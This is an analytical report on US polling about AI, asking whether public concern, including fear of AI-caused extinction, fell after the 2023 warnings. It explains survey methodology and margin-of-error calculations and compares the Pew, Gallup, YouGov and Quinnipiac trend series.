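# Did public concern about AI risk fall after 2023? The polling evidence

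## What would a fall in public concern look like, and how could polls show it?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people report when pollsters ask them about the technology. US pollsters have repeated some of their questions about AI since 2021, which makes it possible to check whether people became more or less worried as AI systems improved and spread. The years after 2023 matter most because US policy changed direction then, and public opinion may or may not have changed with it.

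The warnings of 2023 came close together. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), that it would be "critical" for governments to step in as AI grew more powerful and more dangerous (O'Brien, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). On 30 May, Altman and leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an order requiring companies developing the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests, which check for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, the European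 Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

The first retreat came in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state bill on 29 September 2024 that would have made developers of large models guard against catastrophic harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and size and ignored how people used them. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", so he still accepted that AI could be dangerous. The federal government went further. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and a follow-up order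 in the Federal Register (2025) told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. In February the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration of the Paris summit, part of the series that had begun at Bletchley. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the change as "pro-innovation", and CIO Dive quoted his promise that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre kept a role in testing commercial AI systems, as NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, told its advisers that month.

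This turn may have happened because the public had calmed down and politicians noticed. But a new president, industry lobbying or rivalry with China could have produced the same policies without any change in opinion. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a proposed block on state AI laws, so Congress only partly supported the turn. Polls cannot show why officials acted, but they can show whether concern fell, provided it is clear what "concern" means and how large a change must be to be credible.

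### Four things that "concern" can mean

In its broadest sense, public concern means general worry about AI. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% picked "more concerned than excited" (Pew Research Center, 2025). A parent who dislikes AI-written homework and an engineer who expects machines to take over would both give that answer.

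Pew's other questions give some idea of the reasons for this concern. In the same survey, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and Pew asked roughly half of them to explain their main reason in their own words. The most common reason, at 22%, was that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Another 11% said it was getting hard to tell what is real. Only 9% wrote about AI taking over, and 8% about a lack of control over it.

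Fear of catastrophe is the narrower fear that AI could kill people in very large numbers or end humanity, and pollsters usually measure it by naming the danger. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI might threaten human survival, 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026) cites these figures in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Together they make 73%, compared with the 17% in Pew's survey who brought up loss of control or an AI takeover unprompted. The two surveys differ in date and respondents, but most of the gap probably comes from the prompt. Many people will agree that a danger is worrying once somebody names it, and "somewhat concerned" commits them to very little. Roser takes the 73% as the share who believe that the risk exists, which is reasonable, although Quinnipiac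 asked how worried people were, not how likely they thought the outcome was.

Polls need to ask about support for rules separately from concern, because a person can want AI regulated without being especially worried about it, just as most people favour food inspections without worrying about their meals. Someone can also be anxious about AI but not want rules because they don't trust the government to manage it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found broad public support for regulation but low to middling trust in companies and governments to do it well.

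Concern could also fall in salience, which is how high people rank AI among the issues of the day, especially when they vote. Salience is hard to measure because the list that a pollster reads out affects the ranking. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from after the 2008 presidential election, when pollsters asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they were given no list. An issue as new as AI could easily rank high on a list even if few people would name it unprompted. Yet salience matters more than worry to an official deciding whether a veto will lose votes. Dreksler and colleagues caution that a person's disapproval of a use of AI is a poor guide to whether they will act on it politically.

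These attitudes can change independently. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% to 61% in Pew's surveys, while the share more concerned than excited went from 51% to 50%. A poll that asked only about excitement and concern would have missed this shift. Similarly, salience could drop in an election year dominated by prices and immigration even if nobody had become less afraid of AI.

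### What makes two polls comparable

To measure change, pollsters need a trend question, which they ask in the same words, with the same answer options, of the same population and the same kind of sample, at two or more dates. Survey researchers have plenty of evidence that changing the wording alone can change the results, which they call a wording effect. In January 2003, Pew asked Americans whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% did. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%. If the two versions had run a year apart, a careless reader would have mistaken the difference for a collapse in support for the war.

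Changing the answer options can also change a poll's result. In 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and only 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. Even when a question stays the same, the questions before it can affect the answers. In December 2008, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if Pew had just asked them about Bush's performance, compared with 78% if it had not. A question about AI could be affected in the same way if it follows several about job losses or deepfakes, and news reports of polls rarely mention the earlier questions.

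A survey of registered voters leaves out the many adults who are not registered, so its results don't belong in the same series as those from a survey of all adults. How people take a survey can also affect the results. When Pew moved its US surveys from telephone to online between about 2014 and 2020, some of its trends became harder to interpret, mainly those on sensitive subjects and those where people on the phone had volunteered answers such as "don't know". Its AI surveys changed less, running entirely online until June 2024 and including some telephone interviews since.

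Pew's series, the longest American one on general worry, has one flaw of this kind, which Roser points out in an endnote. In November 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and from December 2022 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The answer options stayed the same, and Pew presents all the results as one trend. The change in wording seems to have had little effect, since 37% were more concerned than excited under the old wording and 38% were thirteen months later under the new one. But a wording effect and a real change may have cancelled each other out, so comparisons that start in December 2022 or later are safer.

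A poll question with identical wording can still measure different things in different years if people come to understand it differently. *Comparability of Measurement in Public Opinion Polls*, an article in *Survey Practice*, argues that this has the same effect as rewriting the question, and gives the phrase "handling the economy" as an example. AI is an obvious case. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Pew illustrated the term with programs that recognise speech or pictures. The share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. Some of the movement in any series of AI polls must come from people picturing a different technology, and no statistical adjustment can remove it. This may matter less for a question about concern than for most, since what people now picture is part of what worries them.

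### Who answers the questions

For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, by address or telephone number. Nearly everyone has some chance of selection, and statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. For its American Trends Panel, for example, Pew picks home addresses at random, mails invitations to the people who live there and then surveys them, mostly online.

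Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up to take surveys, often after seeing a banner advertisement or a social media post. The polling company then weights their answers, counting some people's more than others' so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. This is far cheaper, but weighting cannot correct for insincere answers. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question, in the same format, to its randomly recruited panel a month later and got 3%.

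These errors are worst for rare opinions and for young or Hispanic respondents, because people who click through surveys for the reward tend to claim those identities and often answer yes. Pew acknowledges that opt-in polls can do about as well as other methods at election polling. In polling on AI, opt-in figures on extreme views or young people's opinions need the most caution, and a finding that half of all adults are worried needs less.

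Dreksler and colleagues could classify the sampling in 112 studies of AI opinion from 2014 to 2023. Of these, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited people online and made some effort to match the population, and 43% recruited online with no adjustment. They also wrote in January 2025 that they knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. Pew had asked its question about excitement and concern four times by then, but as one item in broader surveys.

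An opt-in series can still help show whether concern is rising or falling. If a panel always overrepresents worried people by the same amount, the error disappears when one result is subtracted from another. But nobody can guarantee that the error stays constant, since companies change how they recruit and Pew describes the opt-in environment as somewhat unstable. A fall that appears only in opt-in polls would be a reason to look for it in probability samples, but would not be enough to establish that concern fell.

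### The middle option and five surveys from 2026

Some poll questions offer a middle answer for people who feel both ways, or neither, while others make them pick a side. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports six experiments that offered a middle answer to a random half of the sample. Offering it substantially increased the share of neutral replies. According to a later study, *Middle alternatives revisited*, survey designers suspect that besides people with a balanced opinion, a midpoint may attract people who have no opinion and people who lean one way but don't want to make the effort of working out which.

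Roser's comparison, published by Our World in Data in November 2026, shows how much this matters for AI. He gathered five recent American surveys that used probability samples and asked in different ways whether people feel positive or negative about AI.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Results Roser highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm, 34% more good |
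| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% give the positive answer |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

The negative shares in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys differ by only three points, but the positive shares differ by 25. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and only 9% chose the positive one in each survey, so many mildly hopeful people seem to choose the middle answer when there is one. Part of the gap must also come from what the questions asked, since feeling excited about AI is different from expecting it to do good.

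A difference in whether polls offer a middle answer can look like a change in opinion. Comparing Pew's 10% "more excited" from 2025 with Quinnipiac's 34% "more good" from 2026 would wrongly suggest that optimism more than tripled in a year. If a pollster added a middle answer between surveys, the share choosing the worried answer would probably fall even if nobody had changed their mind. News reports can also mislead by leaving out the middle answer. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British government survey in which 43% of adults, the largest group, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% said it had more risks, and 14% said it had more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would give the impression of a public with two pessimists for every optimist.

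Roser's main finding, that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, is solid because all five surveys agree despite their different wordings. But the finding is about 2026, and he compares results over time for only one of the five surveys, Pew's. In Pew's surveys, worried respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Ratios like these exaggerate small changes when one of the numbers is small. Pew's ratio rose from 5.0 to 5.8 between 2025 and 2026 because one answer changed by two points and the other by one.

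### How big a change has to be

Whether two points mean anything depends on the margin of error. This is the range within which chance in picking the sample can move a result, usually calculated so that it holds 95 times out of 100. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) gives the standard formula for a simple random sample of n people, where p is the share giving a certain answer:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

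The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people when the public is evenly divided. Pollsters often publish a somewhat larger figure because weighting adds variability. For the 5,023 people in Pew's 2025 survey, the formula gives 1.4 points, and Pew reports 1.6.

The change between two polls has a wider margin of error than either poll alone, since one result may be a little low and the other a little high. The New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat explains in *Posts from July 2012* (2012) that the margin for a change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. When both polls have the same margin, the margin for the change is about 1.4 times as large. Two polls of 1,000 people therefore have to differ by about 4.5 points before ABC News will call the change statistically significant.

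In the first of Pew's two latest polls, in June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. In the second, in June 2026, 52% were, with a margin of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

margin of the change = √(1.6² + 1.8²) = √(2.56 + 3.24) = √5.80 ≈ 2.4 points

The observed rise of 2 points is smaller than the 2.4-point margin of error, so it could be due to chance. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, because Pew publishes whole percentages and the unrounded difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 points. However, Pew draws both samples from one panel, and StatsChat notes that interviewing some of the same people again reduces the error in a measured change, so the 2.4-point margin is, if anything, too wide. Pew's figures therefore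 do not establish that worry rose between 2025 and 2026, but they make a fall of several points very unlikely.

By the same arithmetic, a fall of three points would stand out from chance in samples as large as Pew's, while ordinary polls of 1,000 people would need a fall of about five. Subgroups need much larger changes. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of 8 points for a group making up 15% of a typical sample, about 160 people. By the rule above, a change within that group would have to exceed 11 points. Many reported shifts among young people or independents, for or against AI, are too small to meet this standard.

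One statistically significant drop is not quite enough to show that concern fell. Margins of error are set so that about one poll in twenty misses by more than its margin. Pew estimates that around 30 of the 590 national polls of the 2012 presidential race did so. A real fall should persist in the next survey and appear in other pollsters' results. Several small declines in a row can also be good evidence, even if none exceeds the margin of error, which is why Pew advises readers to trust a series of polls over any pair.

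These calculations cover only sampling error. They leave out errors from question wording, question order, insincere answers and the absence of people who never respond to surveys. ABC News points out that no margin of sampling error can be calculated for opt-in panels. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Courtney Kennedy, who directed survey research at Pew, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" because readers take it for the whole uncertainty. It works better as a minimum test. A change smaller than the margin needs little explanation, and a larger one could still result from how the pollster conducted the survey.

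### Where a series starts

Pew published its 2026 results under the heading *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Its chart begins in 2021, when 37% were more concerned than excited, and ends at 52%. The August 2023 survey also found 52%, so a chart starting there would have shown no overall change. Both descriptions are accurate. Starting in 2023 is better for checking whether concern fell after that year's alarms, while starting in 2021 shows that concern was already unusually high by then.

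Series that begin in spring 2023 are harder to interpret. Their first interviews took place around the time of Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, when AI catastrophe was widely discussed in the news. If the coverage raised worry for a few weeks, the first reading would be abnormally high, and later readings would fall as worry returned to normal. But many people may have only just discovered ChatGPT and not yet formed a view, in which case the first reading would be too low. Pew's data cannot resolve this, because Pew did not ask its question between December 2022 and the end of July 2023.

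A polling series that begins in late 2024 starts after Newsom's veto and close to the election that returned Trump to office. It can show how opinion moved while the federal government was dismantling Biden's rules, but not whether concern had fallen before the series began. A rise from late 2024 onwards would be equally consistent with a recovery from an earlier dip and with concern that had been growing all along.

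## Did general worry about AI fall after 2023?

Two American polling series on general attitudes to AI start early enough to show any fall in worry after 2023. Pew Research Center has asked about excitement and concern since 2021. Bentley University and Gallup have asked every spring since 2023, as part of a survey about business, whether AI does more harm or more good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results from that survey.

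Two more series start later. YouGov (2025) has figures from December 2024 onwards on how many people expect AI to have negative effects on society. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated questions it had first asked in April 2025. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most other polls give only a snapshot.

| Series | Question | Who answers | Share giving the negative answer |
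|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | US adults, probability sample (5,023 in 2025; 3,488 in 2026) | 37% (1–7 Nov 2021), 38% (12–18 Dec 2022), 52% (31 Jul–6 Aug 2023), 51% (12–18 Aug 2024), 50% (9–15 Jun 2025), 52% (22–28 Jun 2026) |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both? | US adults, probability sample (5,458; 5,835; 3,007; 3,270) | 40% (8–15 May 2023), 31% (29 Apr–6 May 2024), 31% (5–12 May 2025), 39% (4–11 May 2026) |
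| YouGov | Will the effects of AI on society be positive, negative or neither? | US adult citizens, opt-in panel (about 1,100 per survey since June 2025) | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr 2025), 47% (27–30 Jun 2025), 45% (8–11 Aug 2025), 49% (8–10 Jan 2026), 46% (31 Mar–2 Apr 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | In your day-to-day life, will AI do more good than harm or more harm than good? | US adults, probability sample by telephone (1,397 in 2026) | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (19–23 Mar 2026) |

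In the first year after the 2023 warnings about AI, worry barely changed in Pew's surveys, but the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine percentage points in Gallup's.

### Pew's jump and plateau

Between December 2022 and the start of August 2023, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points, by far the largest change in Pew's series. The "more excited" share fell from 15% to 10%, and the "equally concerned and excited" share fell from 46% to 36%, so about two thirds of the net movement came from the latter group. Most of the newly worried were probably people who had mixed feelings about AI in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out.

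Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. Its only decline, from 52% in August 2023 to 50% in June 2025, is small enough to be due to chance if the 2023 survey was about as precise as the later ones. The other answers have been just as stable since 2023, with the excited share between 9% and 11% and the middle share between 36% and 38%.

A flat national total can hide groups moving in different directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes rising worry among adults under 30. A bigger limitation is that Pew asks only which of two feelings is stronger, so someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

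Questions about how strongly people feel are newer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of adults were very concerned about AI and 42% somewhat concerned, while 35% were at least somewhat excited, which means many people feel both. Quinnipiac's trend tables have no earlier figures for these questions, so they cannot show whether worry became more intense while Pew's total did not change.

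### Gallup's fall and recovery

Gallup's harm question provides the best evidence that Americans really did soften towards AI. Bentley-Gallup (2023) surveyed 5,458 adults and found that 40% thought AI did more harm than good. A year later Gallup (2024) surveyed 5,835, and the share was 31%. The standard formula gives these margins of error:

2023: 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 5,458) ≈ 1.3 points

2024: 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 5,835) ≈ 1.2 points

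margin of the change = √(1.3² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.8 points

Sampling chance did not produce the nine-point fall, which was five times as large as the margin of error. Weighting makes the true margin wider, but the fall would be far outside even a doubled margin. The lower level also lasted, since Gallup found 31% again in May 2025.

The eight-point rise from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 is also well outside the margin of error, which is about 2.4 points by the same formula. The 2026 figure is statistically indistinguishable from the 40% of 2023.

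Few of the people who stopped thinking AI does more harm than good came to think it does more good than harm. In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, the share who thought it does equal amounts of harm and good rose from 50% to 56%, while the share who thought it does more good rose only from 10% to 13%.

In the announcement of the 2024 results by Bentley University (2024), Gallup's Stephanie Marken said that concerns about harm had decreased as Americans became more familiar with AI. But in the same announcement, 31% of the people who knew most about AI saw more harm and 22% saw more good. The harm figure is the same as for all adults, so it seems that knowledge was associated with a more favourable view among some people, but not with a smaller share seeing net harm. Later results fit Marken's explanation even less well. The share of Americans calling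 themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and Gallup found that negative views rose too.

Trust in companies also improved for a while, but at a different time. Gallup tracks how many people say they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
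| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |

The 2024 trust figure is derived from Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2024* (2024), which put distrust at 77%. Gallup (2025) reported that since 2023 perceived harm had fallen by nine points and trust had risen by ten. The whole fall in perceived harm came in the first year, when trust hardly moved, and most of the rise in trust came in the second. Even at its highest, trust was a minority view, and Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) found that only 3% of adults trusted businesses a lot.

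### Why Gallup and Pew might disagree

Timing could explain some of the difference. Gallup first polled in mid-May 2023, more than two months before Pew's summer survey, so it may have measured worry at a peak that had partly subsided by August. But the most famous warnings of that year cannot have raised Gallup's first result, because its interviews ended on 15 May, the day before Sam Altman testified to the Senate and two weeks before the extinction statement.

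Gallup's middle answer, "equal amounts", is also more popular than Pew's. Between 50% and 57% of respondents have chosen it, compared with 36% to 38% for Pew's since 2023. A person therefore has to be fairly convinced of the harm to choose Gallup's negative answer, and a slight change of mind can move them back to the middle. But Pew offers a middle answer too, so this can only be part of the explanation.

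The Gallup and Pew results most likely differ because the two pollsters ask about different things. Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, and Pew asks how its spread makes them feel. By spring 2024, someone might have decided that chatbots were doing about as much good as harm but still felt uneasy about where the technology was going. Gallup would no longer have counted that person's answer as negative, but Pew still would have.

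The 2025–26 results support this reading. Gallup's figure rose by eight points while Pew's rose by two. The surveys were only a few weeks apart, in May and June of each year, so timing can hardly explain this second disagreement. Judgements of harm appear to rise and fall more in response to events than the balance between excitement and concern does.

### The series that began after 2023

In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% by the end of June 2025. Each survey has a published margin of error of about 4 points, so a difference between two surveys has to exceed roughly 5.6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, and this one was 13. The differences since then have been too small to count as a change. The share was 45% in August (YouGov, 2025), 49% the following January (YouGov, 2026),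 and 46% at the start of April (YouGov, 2026).

The probability samples do not confirm the rise. Pew's figure fell one point between August 2024 and June 2025, and Gallup's harm figure was the same in May 2025 as a year earlier. By that May, YouGov's figure had already risen seven points from its December level. The December reading may have been unusually low, and YouGov has no earlier figure that would show whether it was. YouGov also asks about the future, so people may have become more pessimistic about what AI would do to society without changing their view of what it was already doing.

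YouGov reported other increases between March and June 2025, but they come from the same two samples, so they are not independent evidence that concern rose. The share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. If the June sample happened to contain more pessimists, every worry would have risen together. One item suggests this may have happened to some extent. The share with little or no trust in AI to give accurate information rose from 43% in March to 50% in June, but was back at 45% in YouGov's spring 2026 survey.

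The series excludes one more YouGov poll because its answer options were different. On 6–9 March 2026, in a poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" as the middle answer and found 47% negative and 16% positive. About three weeks later it used its usual scale, whose middle answer is "neither positive nor negative", and found 46% negative and 31% positive. The negative share was nearly identical, which is some reassurance about the negative shares in the series.

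Quinnipiac's evidence for a rise in 2025–26 is stronger, because its interviewers call randomly chosen telephone numbers. The share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55% in eleven months. The share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Quinnipiac gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for the 2026 survey. If the 2025 margin was similar, both increases exceed the roughly 4.7 points needed for statistical significance.

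More of the new pessimism seems to have come from people who had been undecided than from people who had changed their minds. The share expecting more good than harm in their daily lives fell by four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share giving no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%. Respondents did not feel better informed, since 47% said in 2025 that they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI and 45% said so in 2026. But they were using it more. The share who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's surveys over the same period.

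A shorter series suggests that views then levelled off. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. In June and July, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of this size.

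### Expectations about jobs

Job loss has been one of the main reasons for concern about AI since Pew first asked in 2021, and pollsters have repeated more questions about it than about any other specific worry. The answers depend heavily on whose jobs the question is about.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: fewer US jobs over the next ten years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
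| Pew: fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | – | 64% | – | 71% |
| Quinnipiac: fewer job opportunities for people | – | – | 56% | 70% |
| YouGov: fewer jobs in own industry (workers only) | – | 48% | 31% | 41% |
| YouGov: concerned about losing own job, hours or pay (workers only) | 35% | 35% (March), 34% (August) | 35% | 36% |
| Quinnipiac: concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (workers only) | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |

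Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationwide in all three probability-based series. Each pollster found a statistically significant rise to 2026 in the share expecting fewer jobs. The levels are not comparable, because Gallup asks about ten years, Pew asks about 20 and offers a "not sure" option, and Quinnipiac sets no period. When YouGov asks about the total number of US jobs, a slightly smaller share expects a decrease, and that share has been stable recently. YouGov (2026) found 63% in February, not significantly different from September 2025, and 64% in its spring survey.

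Pew's jobs question also helps explain why its measure of concern levelled off. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points, while the share more concerned than excited rose by one. Both results come from the same surveys, so Pew's sampling cannot be the reason its concern figure stayed flat. Americans became more pessimistic about an important issue, and the question about feelings barely reflected it.

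YouGov's figure on workers' own industries fits worst. The share of employed people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. A little under half of YouGov's respondents have jobs, or about 500 people per survey, so the margin of error is around 6 points for each figure and around 8 for the change between two of them. The 17-point drop is about twice the margin for a change.

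This does not prove that people had relaxed about AI. In the same June 2025 survey, negative expectations for society reached 47%, so these respondents were not generally more cheerful. The share of workers concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay also barely changed, from 34% in August 2024 to 35% in June 2025. The industry figure then rebounded to 41% in spring 2026.

A smaller lull in anxiety about jobs is plausible. Gallup's national forecast dipped by two points in 2025, and concern about people's own jobs in Quinnipiac's polls was three points lower in April 2025 than in May 2023. Neither dip is convincing alone, but both series, like YouGov's industry series, reached a low in 2025 and rose in 2026. If there was a lull, the Gallup and Quinnipiac results suggest it was much smaller than 17 points.

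People consistently expect AI to hurt other workers more than themselves. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 64% of adults expected fewer jobs in the country, 41% of workers expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% of workers were concerned about their own job, hours or pay. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac's business school made the same observation about Quinnipiac's results and called it "a pattern worth watching". The gap may be narrowing, since the share concerned about their own job becoming obsolete rose from 21% to 30% in Quinnipiac's surveys. However, responses to YouGov's version of the question have barely changed since July 2023. YouGov's opt-in sample is weaker evidence, but YouGov has asked its question five times, compared with three for Quinnipiac.

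### Is AI moving too fast?

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too quickly, and most Americans said yes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study of 5,119 adults in February, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

Two polls that YouGov ran for *The Economist* differ by eight points, but the difference disappears when only people who gave an opinion are counted. In May, 71% said "too fast", and in July YouGov (2026) found 63% saying "too quickly". The May answers (71%, 27% and 2%) add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who were unsure, while the July answers (63%, 24% and 2%) add up to only 89%. Among people who gave an opinion in July, 63/89, or 71%, chose "too quickly", the same share as in May.

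Quinnipiac instead asked in March whether AI was moving faster than people had expected, and 51% said it was. People can be surprised by the speed of AI without objecting to it, so this figure isn't comparable with the others. All of these results are from 2026, so they don't show whether the complaint was more or less common in 2023.

### The three years compared

The evidence that worry about AI fell from 2023 to 2024 comes from one question. The share of Americans who thought AI was doing more harm than good had fallen by the time Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024. The share who felt mainly concerned about AI did not change, and neither did workers' worry about their own jobs or the public's low trust in business.

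The evidence is least clear for the year from 2024 to 2025. Pew's and Gallup's main figures were flat, trust in business improved, and workers became less pessimistic about their industries, but YouGov found growing pessimism about AI's effects on society. The federal government made most of its turn during these months. An official who followed Gallup's survey could reasonably have believed that the alarm of 2023 had eased, but Pew's figures did not support that belief.

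Opinion of AI became more negative in 2025–26. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found large increases in perceived or expected harm, and pessimism about jobs grew in every probability-sample series covering the period. Pew's concern figure and YouGov's society figure, however, stayed near their June 2025 levels. YouGov's results would fit with the others if most of the change happened in the middle of 2025, but no pollster asked often enough to establish this. By June 2026, Pew's figure was the same as in August 2023, and Gallup's was one point below its May 2023 level.

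## Did fear that AI could end humanity fall?

The warnings that governments acted on in 2023 were about catastrophe. Most people who are uneasy about AI worry about other things, so general concern could have held steady while fear of catastrophe faded. The most useful series on this fear comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

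| Dates | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
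| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

YouGov (2023) first asked the question shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. It repeated the question within days in a longer survey, and YouGov (2023) asked it again that November. The late 2024 figure comes from *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, Nanji's short summary of YouGov's results. YouGov reported the two figures for 2025 together, and it found 45% in spring 2026.

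The share who were concerned fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered nearly all of that by spring 2026. The series has no data between November 2023 and the low point in November 2024, so the fall could have come at any time in that year. The data therefore don't establish whether concern was already low when Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024.

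YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* adds a partial result from September 2026. Concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. About a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them would add nearly five points to the national figure if nobody else changed. Unless moderates became much less concerned, more Americans in September 2026 than in 2023 feared that AI could end humanity.

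### Testing the fall and the recovery

YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for surveys of 1,100 people and about 3 points for surveys of 2,000. The first sample of April 2023 was much larger, so its margin was about 1 point.

| Period | Change in share concerned | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | −3 points | √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 points | √(3² + 4²) = 5.0 |
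| Late 2024 to June 2025 | +7 points | √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 |
| June 2025 to spring 2026 | +2 points | √(4² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.5 |

The fall during 2024 and the rise by June 2025 are both slightly larger than sampling error would normally produce. YouGov's article compared June with March 2025, when the figure was 37%. That six-point rise barely exceeds the margin of error, and the unrounded rise could be below it.

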